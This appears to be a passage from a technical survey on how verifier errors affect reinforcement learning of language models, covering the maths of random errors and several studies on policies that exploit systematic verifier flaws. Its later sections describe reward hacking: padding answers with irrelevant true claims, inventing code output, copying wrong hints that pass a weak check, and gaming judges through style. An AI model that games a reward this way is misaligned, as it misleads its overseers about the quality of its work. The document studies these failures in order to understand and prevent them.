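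| Model | Biographies | Fact-seeking instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 12% | 20% |
| FLAME | 8% | 20% |
| FactAlign | 11% | 20% |
| KnowRL | 12% | 19% |
| FactGRPO (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' method) | 11% | 25% |

On fact-seeking instructions, FactGRPO had the highest share. The run without the relevance term had about the same share (26%), which again suggests that the term had little effect at this scale. But the audit showed that many of the "irrelevant" labels were wrong, and the supervised stage before reinforcement learning could also have caused the difference.

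Relevance mattered a great deal in the original experiment, and the difference may come from the amount of training. The reproduction was much shorter and updated only a small set of added parameters, so its results don't rule out that the relevance term would work in a full run, or that filler would increase in one.

### Wrong verdicts and misspecified rewards

Filler is a case of reward misspecification, in which the formula rewards something other than what the researchers want. To distinguish this from verifier error, researchers can replace the verdicts with correct ones and rescore the responses. The formula is the cause if the worse response still gets the higher reward, while a change in the order means that wrong verdicts were the cause.

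The two problems can also reinforce each other. Suppose one biography of Ilves contains ten claims about her, seven of them true. A second contains the same ten claims plus ten true statements about architecture in general. In the table, the reward is S/T, and the imperfect verifier has an α of 0.03 and a β of 0.32 for claims about Ilves but accepts every general statement.

| Verdicts | Biography alone | With general statements | Gap |
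|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| From the imperfect verifier | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.26 |

The padded answer scores higher even with perfect verdicts, so the reward itself is misspecified. False refutes widen the gap from 0.15 to 0.26 because they affect specific claims more than general ones. A better verifier could narrow the gap to 0.15 but could not close it. By contrast, the verifier causes the distortions from the boathouse and the wrong publication date, since with correct verdicts the boathouse would raise S/T and the wrong date would lower it.

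Correcting the formula requires some measure of relevance. Amatya and colleagues suggest giving credit only to claims that are supported and relevant. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) similarly uses a reward based on F1, where precision depends on whether material is necessary as well as correct. *From Refuse to Richness* instead tests rewards based on rubrics, which list what a good answer to each prompt should cover.

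These approaches add another judgement that can be wrong. If a relevance check wrongly removes a true claim about Ilves, the policy loses credit for it, just as it would after a false refute. The errors in the relevance labels from Amatya and colleagues' audit were mostly relevant claims marked as irrelevant, so using those labels in a reward would have reduced some of the padding but raised the effective β for relevant claims.

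## What random verdict errors do to the policy gradient

Random verdict errors shrink the expected policy-gradient update without changing its direction, because the chance of an error depends only on whether the claim is true. This holds as long as the verifier is more likely to accept a true claim than a false one.

### Why the update shrinks by J

The derivation is simplest for a verifier that gives each whole response one verdict, as in mathematics. Let r be 1 for a right response and 0 for a wrong one, and let r̃ be the reward the verifier gives. A right response earns 1 − β on average and a wrong one α, so:

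E[r̃ | r] = α + Jr

The group mean contains the same α, which disappears when the algorithm subtracts the mean:

E[r̃ᵢ − mean(r̃)] = (α + Jrᵢ) − (α + J mean(r)) = J(rᵢ − mean(r))

With random verdict errors, the expected advantage is J times the advantage that correct verdicts would have given. These errors don't depend on what the response says, so J multiplies every term in the policy gradient, and the expected update is J times the correct one.

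Suppose two of four answers are right, α is 0.1 and β is 0.3, so J is 0.6. The right answers receive an average reward of 0.7 and the wrong ones 0.1. Subtracting the mean of 0.4 leaves advantages of +0.3 and −0.3, compared with +0.5 and −0.5 under correct verdicts.

If J is zero, right and wrong answers receive the same average reward, and the policy has nothing to learn from. This can happen even when β is low, as with a verifier that accepts 90% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones. If J is negative, wrong answers receive more reward on average, and training makes them more likely.

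Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, extended this reasoning from one update to a whole training run. In the simplest version of their model, the probability w that the policy answers a prompt wrongly changes as follows:

dw/dt = −η (J/σ) w²(1 − w)²

Here η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the verifier's reward. Every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J determines whether w falls towards 0 or rises towards 1. For any positive J, w eventually approaches the same value, and the size of J affects only how long that takes. This result assumes very small steps and no penalty for moving away from the starting model.

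### Dividing by the standard deviation

GRPO's usual division by the group's standard deviation does not completely undo the shrinkage. It would if every reward were exactly α + Jr, where r is the correct reward. (For the same reason, Cai and colleagues apply their corrections for known error rates after this step, which would otherwise cancel them.) But α + Jr is only an average, and the variation of individual verdicts around it also adds to the standard deviation.

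When each response gets one verdict, dividing by σ barely offsets the effect of verdict errors. Rad and colleagues show that the expected gap between a right and a wrong response is J/σ. If half the responses are right, σ is 0.50 with correct verdicts and 0.49 with the error rates above. The gap falls from 2 to 1.22, or 61% of its size with correct verdicts.

When a reward averages many claims, random errors partly cancel within each response. The table uses the error rates estimated from the VeriScore audit for biographies (α = 0.03, β = 0.32, J = 0.65). It assumes large groups, independent errors, and true precisions with mean 0.62 and standard deviation 0.10.

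| Claims per response | Share of the correct advantage that remains, without division | With division |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| 28 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| So many that errors average out | 0.65 | 1.00 |

Dividing by the standard deviation of a group's rewards makes verdict errors more harmful for short responses, because most of the spread in their rewards comes from those errors. It also magnifies errors when the responses in a group are equally accurate, because it turns small random differences between their rewards into advantages as large as those from real differences.

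### Experiments with random errors

Several studies have added random errors to accurate verifiers and then tested the trained policy with correct verdicts. Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs and randomly flipped verdicts, independently for each response. They ran each setting five times, with two passes through 10,239 problems per run.

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) also used Python problems, with Qwen3-8B as the main policy. Each problem had three unit tests, and the reward was the share of tests the program passed. In their main experiment, they sometimes inverted every test result for all 16 responses in a group.

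The survey by Gupta and Joshi describes two further studies. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper than the Summit*, Lv and colleagues (2025) trained with PPO and flipped the rewards for a share of mathematics questions. PPO is an older algorithm that estimates a baseline with a second network instead of by comparing a group of answers. In *Noise-Corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri and colleagues (2025) flipped rewards independently.

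The last column below gives the improvement over the untrained policy as a share of the improvement with correct verdicts.

| Policy and task | Errors applied to | α | β | J | Improvement kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, code | Each response | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, code | Each response | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, code | Each response | 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 23% |
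| Qwen2.5-3B, code | Each response | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, code | Each response | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | None; accuracy fell from 12.8% to 0.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, code | Whole group | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 99% |
| Qwen3-8B, code | Whole group | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 95% |
| Qwen3-8B, code | Whole group | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 79% |
| Qwen3-8B, code | Whole group | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | None; average reward fell from 0.49 to 0.36 |
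| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | Whole question | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 95% |

As the theory predicts, policies improved when J was positive, gained little or nothing when it was zero, and collapsed when it was −0.1. However, the collapse was much faster than such a small J would suggest. Rad and colleagues point out that a failing policy may write longer responses, which earned nothing if they ran past the length limit. Those extra rejections could have pushed J further below zero.

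The other results are harder to reconcile. A policy that keeps 95% of its improvement at a J of 0.2 makes random errors seem almost harmless, yet Rad and colleagues' policy kept only 73% at a J of 0.7. In El Mansouri and colleagues' experiments, random flips reduced performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues flipped 30% of questions, even though J was still 0.4.

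### False supports and false refutes at the same J

Rad and colleagues' two runs with a J of 0.3 differed only in the direction of error. The policy scored 16.0% when the verifier rejected many correct programs and 14.6% when it accepted many wrong ones. They link this difference to the speed of learning late in training, but under their formula late learning is faster when β is zero, which would favour the run that accepted many wrong programs.

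Division by the standard deviation, σ, offers a better explanation. Only 12.8% of the policy's programs were right at the start. The verifier with a β of 0.7 would accept about 4% of all programs, and the one with an α of 0.7 about 74%. The first verifier therefore has a smaller σ, and its J/σ is about 2.3 times as large. In groups of eight, where σ is only a rough estimate, that ratio falls to about 1.25 if every problem is equally hard.

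Once the policy gets more than half its answers right, random false supports should do less damage than random false refutes at the same J. The opposite result came from a policy that was mostly wrong, so it doesn't establish a general rule that false supports do more damage.

Plesner and colleagues also varied α and β separately, but their design can't show which kind of error does more harm. For each group of responses, they decided at random whether to reject all the correct ones and, separately, whether to accept all the incorrect ones. If only one of these happened, all responses got the same reward and the advantages were zero. If both happened, the advantages reversed. Swapping α and β doesn't change the probabilities of these outcomes.

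### Why the results differ

**The unit of error** matters even when the average reward is the same. Plesner and colleagues compared four ways of flipping 10% of test results. The table gives the share of tests passed at the end of training, including a small penalty for missing code.

| What they flipped | Qwen3-8B | GLM4-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| All results for a group | 0.883 | 0.895 |
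| One test, for every response in a group | 0.881 | 0.869 |
| All tests for one response | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| Individual test results | 0.852 | 0.864 |

Errors made independently on each response did more damage than errors that inverted a whole group's verdicts, although most of these settings had only one or two runs. One likely reason is their effect on groups where every response is right. Inverting the whole group still gives every response the same reward, so every advantage is zero. But if each of 16 right responses has an independent 10% chance of rejection, there is an 81% chance that at least one is rejected. If exactly one is, its advantage is −3.87 and the others get +0.26. These errors average out over many groups, but they make individual updates less reliable.

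The training budget affects how much the random errors average out. Plesner and colleagues trained on only 374 problems, and judging by their batch size, the policy saw each one about 33 times, with new random errors each time. Rad and colleagues' policy saw each problem twice. With a J of 0.5 and no division by the standard deviation, training takes about twice as long to reach the same point, so if a run stops early, the errors will appear to have done permanent harm. Rad and colleagues' experiments were too short to show whether the noisy runs would have caught up.

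Part of the improvement in Plesner and colleagues' runs may also have come from the penalty for responses without a proper code block, which always applied, even when the test results were inverted. The untrained policy often reached the length limit before finishing, so it could gain a lot by learning to complete its answers. The researchers could not separate this gain from better programming.

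With a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving away from the starting model, random verdict errors can permanently lower accuracy instead of only delaying learning. Rad and colleagues show that training with this penalty settles at an accuracy that depends on J. In the earlier formula for the best policy under such a penalty, correct verdicts multiply the odds of a right answer by e^(1/κ), where κ is the weight of the penalty. Random errors reduce this factor to e^(J/κ).

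Suppose the policy starts with 20% of its answers right and the penalty weight κ is 0.25. Training on correct verdicts would raise this to 93%, while training on verdicts with a J of 0.5 would raise it to only 65%, however long training lasts. With a κ of 0.001, as in the main Binary RAR run, accuracy would end up near 100% in both cases. The penalty therefore limits final accuracy noticeably only when κ is large relative to J.

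El Mansouri and colleagues used a KL penalty and a fixed number of passes, both of which could have contributed to their large losses. They also left out clipping, which GRPO normally uses to limit how far one batch can move the policy. In a short test, restoring clipping raised the results with random errors by about 6 points. Plesner and colleagues' analysis suggests why. When verdicts carry no information, the clipped objective has zero average gradient within the permitted range, but it pulls the policy back if an update has moved it outside.

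**The model being trained** also affects the outcome, and J doesn't capture this. Llama-3.1-8B may be unstable in this kind of training even without verifier errors. In Plesner and colleagues' runs with correct tests, its reward peaked at 0.658 and then fell to 0.505.

Qwen models can improve even when rewards are random. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause, but one explanation is that many of the test problems were already in Qwen's training data. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, so the apparent tolerance of training to random errors may partly reflect that choice.

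### Correlated errors within a group

The usual argument for averaging over a group assumes that the verifier's errors on different responses are independent. Xin (2026) tested this assumption in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, using 24,998 groups of eight answers that Qwen2.5-1.5B wrote to mathematics problems. The intraclass correlation, which measures how much more alike errors are within a group than across groups, was 0.53 (95% interval 0.50 to 0.56). By the calculation used earlier for panels of judges, eight answers would carry as much information about the verifier's errors as 1.7 independent ones.

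The correlation was 0.69 when the answer was a square root, 0.47 when it was a fraction, and about zero when it had units. This fits the idea that answers to the same problem share a format that the checker handles badly.

Shared difficulty could produce a similar correlation, as Xin acknowledges. Suppose a verifier never errs on half the prompts and errs on 50% of responses to the others. Even if its errors are independent within each prompt, pooling all the prompts gives a correlation of 0.33. The study's correlation also didn't use its human labels, so it's unclear how the study decided which verdicts were errors. If it counted rejections of wrong answers as errors, the correlation would mostly reflect problem difficulty. Xin did not train a policy, so the study doesn't show how such correlation affects learning.

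A high correlation is not necessarily harmful. Consider four biographies of Marta Ilves that deserve rewards of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5:

| Error | Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 | +1.34, +0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |
| Every reward is 0.1 too low | 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 | +1.34, +0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |
| Every claim fails | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Every verdict is inverted | 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 | −1.34, −0.45, +0.45, +1.34 |
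| Only the first reward is 0.2 too low | 0.6, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 | 0, +1.41, 0, −1.41 |

The baseline removes an error only if the error shifts every reward by the same amount, as in the earlier case where every biography described Ilves as Estonian. If only the first biography contains the misjudged claim, the error counts against that biography alone. An outage of the search service could produce the third row, which wastes the group but doesn't push the policy in a wrong direction. Plesner and colleagues deliberately created the case in the fourth row. A claim verifier is unlikely to do this by accident, since it would have to reject every true claim and accept every false one.

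### From whole responses to claims

The experiments above used mathematics and code, apart from one small test by Plesner and colleagues on science questions, so extending their results to factuality training relies on the algebra. The algebra still holds when the reward is the share of supported claims, and subtracting the group mean again leaves J times the correct advantage. If α and β are the same for all claims, errors should mostly slow learning, subject to the same limits of budget, KL penalty and model.

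The result doesn't hold for every way of combining verdicts. Under an all-or-nothing reward, false refutes affect long responses most, so the response-level error depends on length and is no longer random.

It also fails when different types of claim have different error rates. If α and J depend on the response y, the expected update has two parts:

E[J(y) r ∇θ log πθ(y | x)] + E[α(y) ∇θ log πθ(y | x)]

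When α is constant, the second part is zero, because making some responses more likely makes others less likely by the same total amount. When α varies, the second part pushes the policy towards responses whose false claims the verifier is more likely to accept. Variation in J distorts the first part too, since true content earns more reward in some responses than in others. Cai and colleagues likewise note that their correction leaves some bias when error rates depend on content.

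For example, suppose two biographies of Ilves each have ten claims. The first has seven true claims, all about famous buildings, and three false ones. The second has nine true claims, four about famous buildings and five about village projects, and one false one. The table compares a verifier that rejects 22% of all true claims with one that rejects 5% of true claims about famous buildings and 60% of true claims about village projects. Across the two biographies, both verifiers reject about the same share of true claims, and α is 0.03 for both.

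| Biography | True precision | Expected reward, same β for all claims | Expected reward, β depends on type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly famous buildings | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Includes village projects | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.58 |

The first verifier ranks the biographies correctly, while the second favours the less accurate one. The second verifier's J is positive for both types of claim (0.92 and 0.37), so a positive J within each type doesn't guarantee a correct ranking. An audit that reported only the average β would show no difference between the two verifiers, but the first would slow learning and the second would train the policy to leave out village projects.

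Differences in β between prompts are less serious, because GRPO compares only answers to the same prompt. If β is higher for every claim about an obscure architect than for every claim about a famous one, the policy learns more slowly from the prompt about the obscure architect, at least when advantages are not divided by the standard deviation.

Even with uniform error rates, a claim verifier's errors may average out less than those in the experiments. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time the policy returned to a problem, which they say doesn't model persistent blind spots. A claim verifier that can't find evidence for the memoir once will probably fail to find it again, so repeated training on the same prompt would repeat the error instead of cancelling it.

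## When the policy learns to exploit systematic errors

Random errors mostly slow training, because no behaviour reliably triggers them. But if a verifier consistently accepts one kind of false claim, the policy can get more reward by making such claims more often, which raises α during training. Some systematic errors cause only a short delay, while others destroy the ability that training was supposed to improve.

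### Planted errors in arithmetic

Egashira and colleagues provide the most controlled evidence. They trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a computer can check exactly, so they could plant an error in the verifier and still track true accuracy. Their two main policies, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, answered about 20% of problems correctly before training. They trained each policy for 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, using four answers to each of 64 new problems per step.

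The table shows the percentage of test answers that were right after training.

| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 | – |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 | Delay |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1 | 80.0 | Delay |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2 | 93.0 | Delay |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 | Plateau |
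| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 | Collapse |

Systematic false refutes only delayed learning, because the policies learned to avoid whatever triggered them. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English, so β started close to 1. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to evade the language detector by inserting repetitive words.

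This reassuring result may not carry over to factuality training. A policy can change the language or format of a sum and still give the right answer. But if the verifier can't find evidence for Marta Ilves's memoir, the policy can avoid the false refute only by leaving the memoir out.

Systematic false supports did lasting damage. When the verifier accepted approximate answers, α rose to nearly 1 within about 50 steps. Almost every answer then earned full reward, so further training did little to make the policy more precise. In the "Certainly" runs, the policy learned to start with that word, but the working that followed was mostly correct. Qwen still solved 90% of the problems in at least one of 16 attempts, about the same as after training with correct verdicts, but it was much less reliable on a single attempt.

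With "python", the policy learned to write code and make up the code's output instead of doing normal arithmetic. Qwen solved only 4% of the problems in 16 attempts. The verifier could detect the other word just as easily, but the policy still did normal arithmetic when using it.

### Which planted errors spread

To predict the outcome, Egashira and colleagues measured two things before training: how often the trigger appeared, and whether answers containing it tended to be right. They call the second the conditional advantage:

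C(t) = average of A* over the answers that contain trigger t

A* is the group-relative advantage under correct verdicts. A positive C(t) means that answers with the trigger are better than average.

They then trained OLMo about 60 times, each time with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Each phrase appeared in 5–15% of the untrained model's answers. Four of the runs show the pattern:

| Trigger | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
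|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

Triggers with a positive conditional advantage became more common even when they started out rare, because training on correct answers also reinforced them. Accuracy then plateaued. Triggers with a negative conditional advantage caused a collapse if they were common, but usually faded if they were rare. When the trigger was "reason step by", the policy ended up repeating the prompt instead of answering.

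Frequency and conditional advantage have to stay separate because their product doesn't reliably predict which run ends with the higher reward. The product for "let me verify" falls between those for "reason step by" and "add the first", but its run ended with a higher reward than either of theirs.

A low initial error rate therefore does not ensure that training will go well. If OLMo starts with about 16% of its answers right, a verifier that accepts "reason step by" has an initial α of roughly 0.14 and a J of 0.86. Training with this verifier led to collapse, while a verifier that accepts half of all wrong answers at random caused only a delay, despite its much higher initial α. In another comparison, the researchers halved the range of approximate answers that the verifier accepted, keeping only those on one side of the right answer. This lowered the initial α but made the final result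 worse, especially for OLMo.

Some triggers are hard to exploit. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so the verifier's error on "python" answers had no effect. When the verifier accepted wrong answers of a certain length, α mostly stayed below 0.3, probably because length is hard to control precisely. Exploitation also depends on how consistently the verifier makes the error. When it accepted "python" answers only 80% of the time, training no longer fully collapsed, and at 50% the policy stopped exploiting the error.

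### When wrongly accepted responses take over

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) derives a condition under which wrong responses make up a growing share of accepted ones. It assumes that the verifier gives one verdict per response and accepts every correct response. Let c be the probability that a response is correct, h the probability that it is wrong but accepted, and p = c + h the probability that it is accepted. The share of accepted responses that are wrong is q = h/p.

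**Step 1.** This share grows when h rises faster than c in proportion to its size, which means that log(h/c) is rising.

**Step 2.** Let s_C, s_H and s_N be the gradients of the log-probabilities of correct, wrongly accepted and rejected responses. Each gradient points in the direction that increases its group's probability fastest.

**Step 3.** Training moves the parameters along g, the gradient of p. The rate of change is therefore:

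d/dt log(h/c) = (s_H − s_C) · g

The dot product is positive when the two directions broadly agree.

**Step 4.** There are two ways to write g. Because p = c + h, it equals p[(1 − q)s_C + q s_H]. Because the three probabilities add up to 1, it also equals −(1 − p)s_N. Multiplying the first expression by 1 − p, the second by p, and adding them gives:

g = p(1 − p)[(s_C − s_N) + q(s_H − s_C)]

**Step 5.** Substituting this into step 3 gives:

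d/dt log(h/c) = p(1 − p)[(s_H − s_C) · (s_C − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_C‖²]

Wrong responses grow as a share of accepted ones whenever the expression in square brackets is positive.

Moya and colleagues call the first term correctness-to-hack leakage. It is positive when learning to prefer correct responses over rejected ones also favours wrongly accepted responses over correct ones. For example, if the verifier rejects vague biographies, training favours specific ones. If the policy can produce specific details more easily by guessing than by recalling facts, training may favour wrong guesses most. The term can also be negative, which holds wrong responses back.

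The second term, hack bias, is never negative. When more of the accepted responses are wrong, more of the reward gradient comes from them. This can create a feedback loop, but the gradients change during training, so growth at one moment doesn't guarantee growth later.

### An example with three outcomes

Suppose Marta Ilves is Finnish, but some web pages list her as Finnish and others as Estonian, and the verifier accepts either answer. The policy outputs "Finnish" 10% of the time and "Estonian" 30% of the time. The verifier rejects the other 60% of its answers, which give other nationalities.

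In the simplest model, each outcome has its own adjustable score, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The leakage term is then always −1 and the bias term is 2q, so "Estonian" gains on "Finnish" only if it makes up more than half of the accepted answers. Here it makes up three quarters. Following the equations step by step gives:

| Stage | Finnish | Estonian | Rejected | Wrong share of accepted |
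|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 30% | 60% | 75% |
| Early | 12% | 48% | 40% | 80% |
| Middle | 11% | 72% | 16% | 86% |
| Late | 7% | 90% | 4% | 93% |

At first, both accepted answers become more common and the rejected ones less common, so accuracy rises slightly. Later, "Estonian" also displaces "Finnish", and accuracy falls. The average reward rises throughout, from 0.40 to 0.96. The verifier's J is 0.67 at the start, so a positive J isn't enough to prevent this decline when errors are systematic. If the policy had started with 30% "Finnish" and 10% "Estonian", "Finnish" would reach 90% under the same equations.

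A real policy's outcomes share parameters, so a wrong answer doesn't need such a head start. Moya and colleagues trained Qwen2-0.5B to replace digits according to given rules, with a verifier that checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint that was wrong except for those two digits. Before reinforcement learning, the model trained on equal numbers of correct answers and wrong answers that the verifier would accept. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's test answers, but only 2.2% were correct. Copying the hint satisfies the verifier on every prompt, while a correct answer requires applying the rules each time, so copying was probably easier to reinforce.

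### Verifiers that overlook padding

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) studied explanations rather than final answers. A program decides whether to allow or block an action based on ten features, such as the user's role, and the policy has to explain the decision by citing the features that caused it. Because only 124,416 situations are possible, the researchers could calculate exactly which features mattered and compare every verifier's score with the true one.

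One verifier checked whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision. It did not penalise irrelevant features, so an explanation could earn a high score by citing nearly every feature. A recall-only verifier had a similar weakness, because it checked how many of the important features the explanation cited without penalising extra ones. The table gives results from one 150-step run with each verifier. The policy's true score was 0.731 at the start.

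| Verifier | Final true score | Features cited, early to late |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838 | 5.3 to 3.9 |
| Checks that cited features are sufficient | 0.667 | 6.0 to 7.5 |
| Recall only | 0.692 | 6.1 to 7.4 |
| Checks only the decision | 0.714 | 6.2 to 4.6 |
| Random 15% error on each feature | 0.678 | 5.8 to 4.3 |
| Has an outdated version of the program | 0.875 | 5.0 to 3.3 |
| Language model as judge | 0.865 | 5.3 to 4.2 |

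With the sufficiency verifier, the policy scored 0.940 on new cases while its true score was 0.667. In one late example, it cited eight features when three explained the decision. Random errors lowered the true score almost as much but didn't lead the policy to cite unnecessary features. An error rate of 15% on each of ten features affects about 80% of responses. The verifier that checked only the decision soon gave full marks to every response in most groups, so 137 of the 150 steps had no learning signal.

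Arunkumar and colleagues found that two properties of a verifier predicted these patterns before training: how often it prefers the worse of two explanations, and whether it tends to score explanations too high or too low. An outdated program did no harm because it rarely changed which explanation scored higher. Verifiers that scored explanations too high did more damage than others with the same rate of wrong preferences, because they rewarded something the policy could learn to do.

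In ten further runs with different software and models, training with the sufficiency verifier always produced a worse policy than training with exact scoring, though in three runs the gap was within two standard errors. The gap ranged from 0.02 to 0.10, compared with 0.22 in the original experiment, and the researchers could not explain why it was smaller. For one model, the gap was much larger when training started from a better-trained version, so a policy may need some skill before it can exploit a verifier.

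Like a factuality reward with no relevance term, the sufficiency verifier rewards material that a reader doesn't need, even when each item is correct.

### Verifiers with natural errors

Researchers designed all the errors discussed so far. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied errors that already existed in MBPP, a popular set of Python problems. MBPP has about three tests per problem, and some wrong programs pass them all. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 problems using either these tests or a separate set with about 105 per problem, with five runs of 400 steps each.

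The original tests gave 8.37 percentage points more reward during training than the larger test set, but the policies trained on them did only 0.20 points worse on new problems, with a one-sided 95% upper limit of 0.75 points. The share of accepted programs that failed the larger set showed no clear increase, at 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. A detailed audit found that about half of these programs were truly wrong, while most of the others reflected problems with the larger tests or the checking process.

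The policy had some opportunity to exploit the tests. In about 12% of the groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program had failed the larger test set, so only wrong programs received positive advantage. But the wrong programs had little in common, and all 55 from the problem with the most persistent errors were different. The untrained models also produced the same wrong outputs, so training seems to have rewarded existing mistakes without teaching new ones.

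Zhang also trained two other model families for 800 steps and again found no growth, although for one the test could easily have missed a small increase. All the models had between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, and the programs were short. Larger models might still find a general way to pass weak tests.

Language models used as verifiers have fared worse. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) describes mathematics training in which a policy exploited a verifier fine-tuned from a language model. The researchers sampled 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint and had GPT-4o judge the policy's answers. The verifier's rewards diverged from GPT-4o's, which fell steeply near the end of training. The problem also occurred in general science.

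*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is closer to claim checking, because a language model judges each response against several criteria. On medical and science prompts, GPT-4o-mini agreed with a panel of reference models on 76–82% of criteria, and GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92%. Training with GPT-4o-mini produced a clearer gap between the reward and the panel's judgement, and that policy performed best at step 200. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B kept improving until the end of training, although the panel still rejected some of the new credit the verifier gave it.

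One likely reason for the difference is that a weak test suite has separate gaps for each problem, while a language model may have weaknesses that the policy can exploit on many prompts. A claim verifier has both kinds of weakness, since its evidence varies by claim but the same model gives every verdict.

### Which factuality errors are exploitable?

A policy can exploit a verifier error only if it can produce what causes the error and gets more reward for doing so than for honest content. The table shows whether each of the four sources of error from earlier sections meets both conditions.

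| Source | Can the policy produce the cause? | Does it pay more than honest content? | Evidence from factuality training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage gap | Yes, by choosing obscure details | Only if missing evidence costs nothing and the honest alternative risks a penalty | No sign of more obscure inventions |
| Repeated misconception | Yes, if it has learned the misconception | Yes, if the verifier rejects the correct version | None |
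| Shared belief | Yes, it already makes the claim | Yes, if the verifier rejects the truth or the policy would otherwise omit the claim | Nobody has tracked such claims during training |
| Decomposition error | Yes, by repeating facts or joining true ones falsely | Often, if the reward is the share of supported claims | None for false links or deliberate repetition |

**Coverage gaps** mainly cause false refutes, which the policy can avoid but not exploit under most rewards. If the reward penalises only contradictions, however, the policy could exploit the gaps by replacing a checkable date with an invented detail that no page mentions. Chen, Asai and colleagues used such a reward, but their policy made fewer claims instead, which was just as safe from the penalty and probably easier.

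The policy can exploit a verifier's repeated misconceptions even if they affect few facts. If the verifier always accepts the wrong year for Ilves's memoir and rejects the right one, α and β are both 1 for this fact and J is −1, even if J is high on average. Training then favours the wrong year whenever a group contains both years. A rare local error is harder to exploit because the policy has to produce the wrong claim by chance before training can reinforce it.

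**Shared beliefs** are probably the most exploitable source of false supports, because the policy already produces them often. The arithmetic results suggest a plateau rather than a collapse, because guessing nationality from a name is usually right and so resembles "Certainly" more than "python". If the guess is right 70% of the time and the verifier always accepts it, the policy gets no extra reward for learning the other 30%. Li and colleagues report improved scores for a reward based on the model's own knowledge, which is compatible with a plateau because the average can rise while the shared mistakes remain.

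**Decomposition errors** are the errors the policy controls most directly, because they depend on how it writes. The best-documented case is padding with true but irrelevant claims, although this involves no false support. Padding clearly increased only in the original runs by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, not in the reproduction. Amatya and colleagues found that removing irrelevant claims lowered measured precision by 4–15 percentage points for all the methods that gave long answers, so padding could affect the score considerably.

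The policy may also learn to raise its reward through style. When Chen, Asai and colleagues tested a reward that rated responses from 0 to 10, the policy learned to write in styles that earned high ratings. Those ratings covered whole responses, and nobody has shown that a policy can use style in the same way to get false claims accepted when they are checked one at a time.

### Are false supports too scattered to learn?

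Exploitation may be rare in factuality training. A wrongly accepted birth year earns reward only in that person's biography. The policy may see that prompt only once or twice, and a single verdict changes the reward by only a few hundredths. Zhang's results fit this view, since the accepted wrong programs were varied and didn't become more common.

False claims that look unrelated can come from the same strategy. In Egashira and colleagues' experiment with approximate answers, every problem was new and had its own wrong answers. The policy still learned to exploit the verifier, because the verifier accepted nearly correct answers to all of them. Similarly, "Ilves is Estonian" and "Oboh is Nigerian" are different claims that could both come from guessing nationality from a name.

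Suppose training uses 32,000 groups of four biographies, the same number of groups as in the arithmetic experiment. Each biography has 28 claims, and its reward is the share of them that the verifier accepts. Changing one claim from rejected to accepted then raises the reward by 1/28, or about 0.036.

| Cause of the false support | Groups where it can affect training | Size of the reward difference compared with its standard error |
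|---|---|---|
| A false fact specific to one prompt | 1 | 0.25 |
| A habit found in 1% of all biographies | About 1,260 | 9 |

The calculation uses the earlier estimates of verifier error and variation in precision for biographies. An isolated false fact is lost among other differences between responses, but a habit that appears in only 1% of biographies produces a clear signal if the verifier accepts it consistently. Training also has to reinforce the habit itself, which is harder when each response contains 28 claims and receives only one reward for the whole response.

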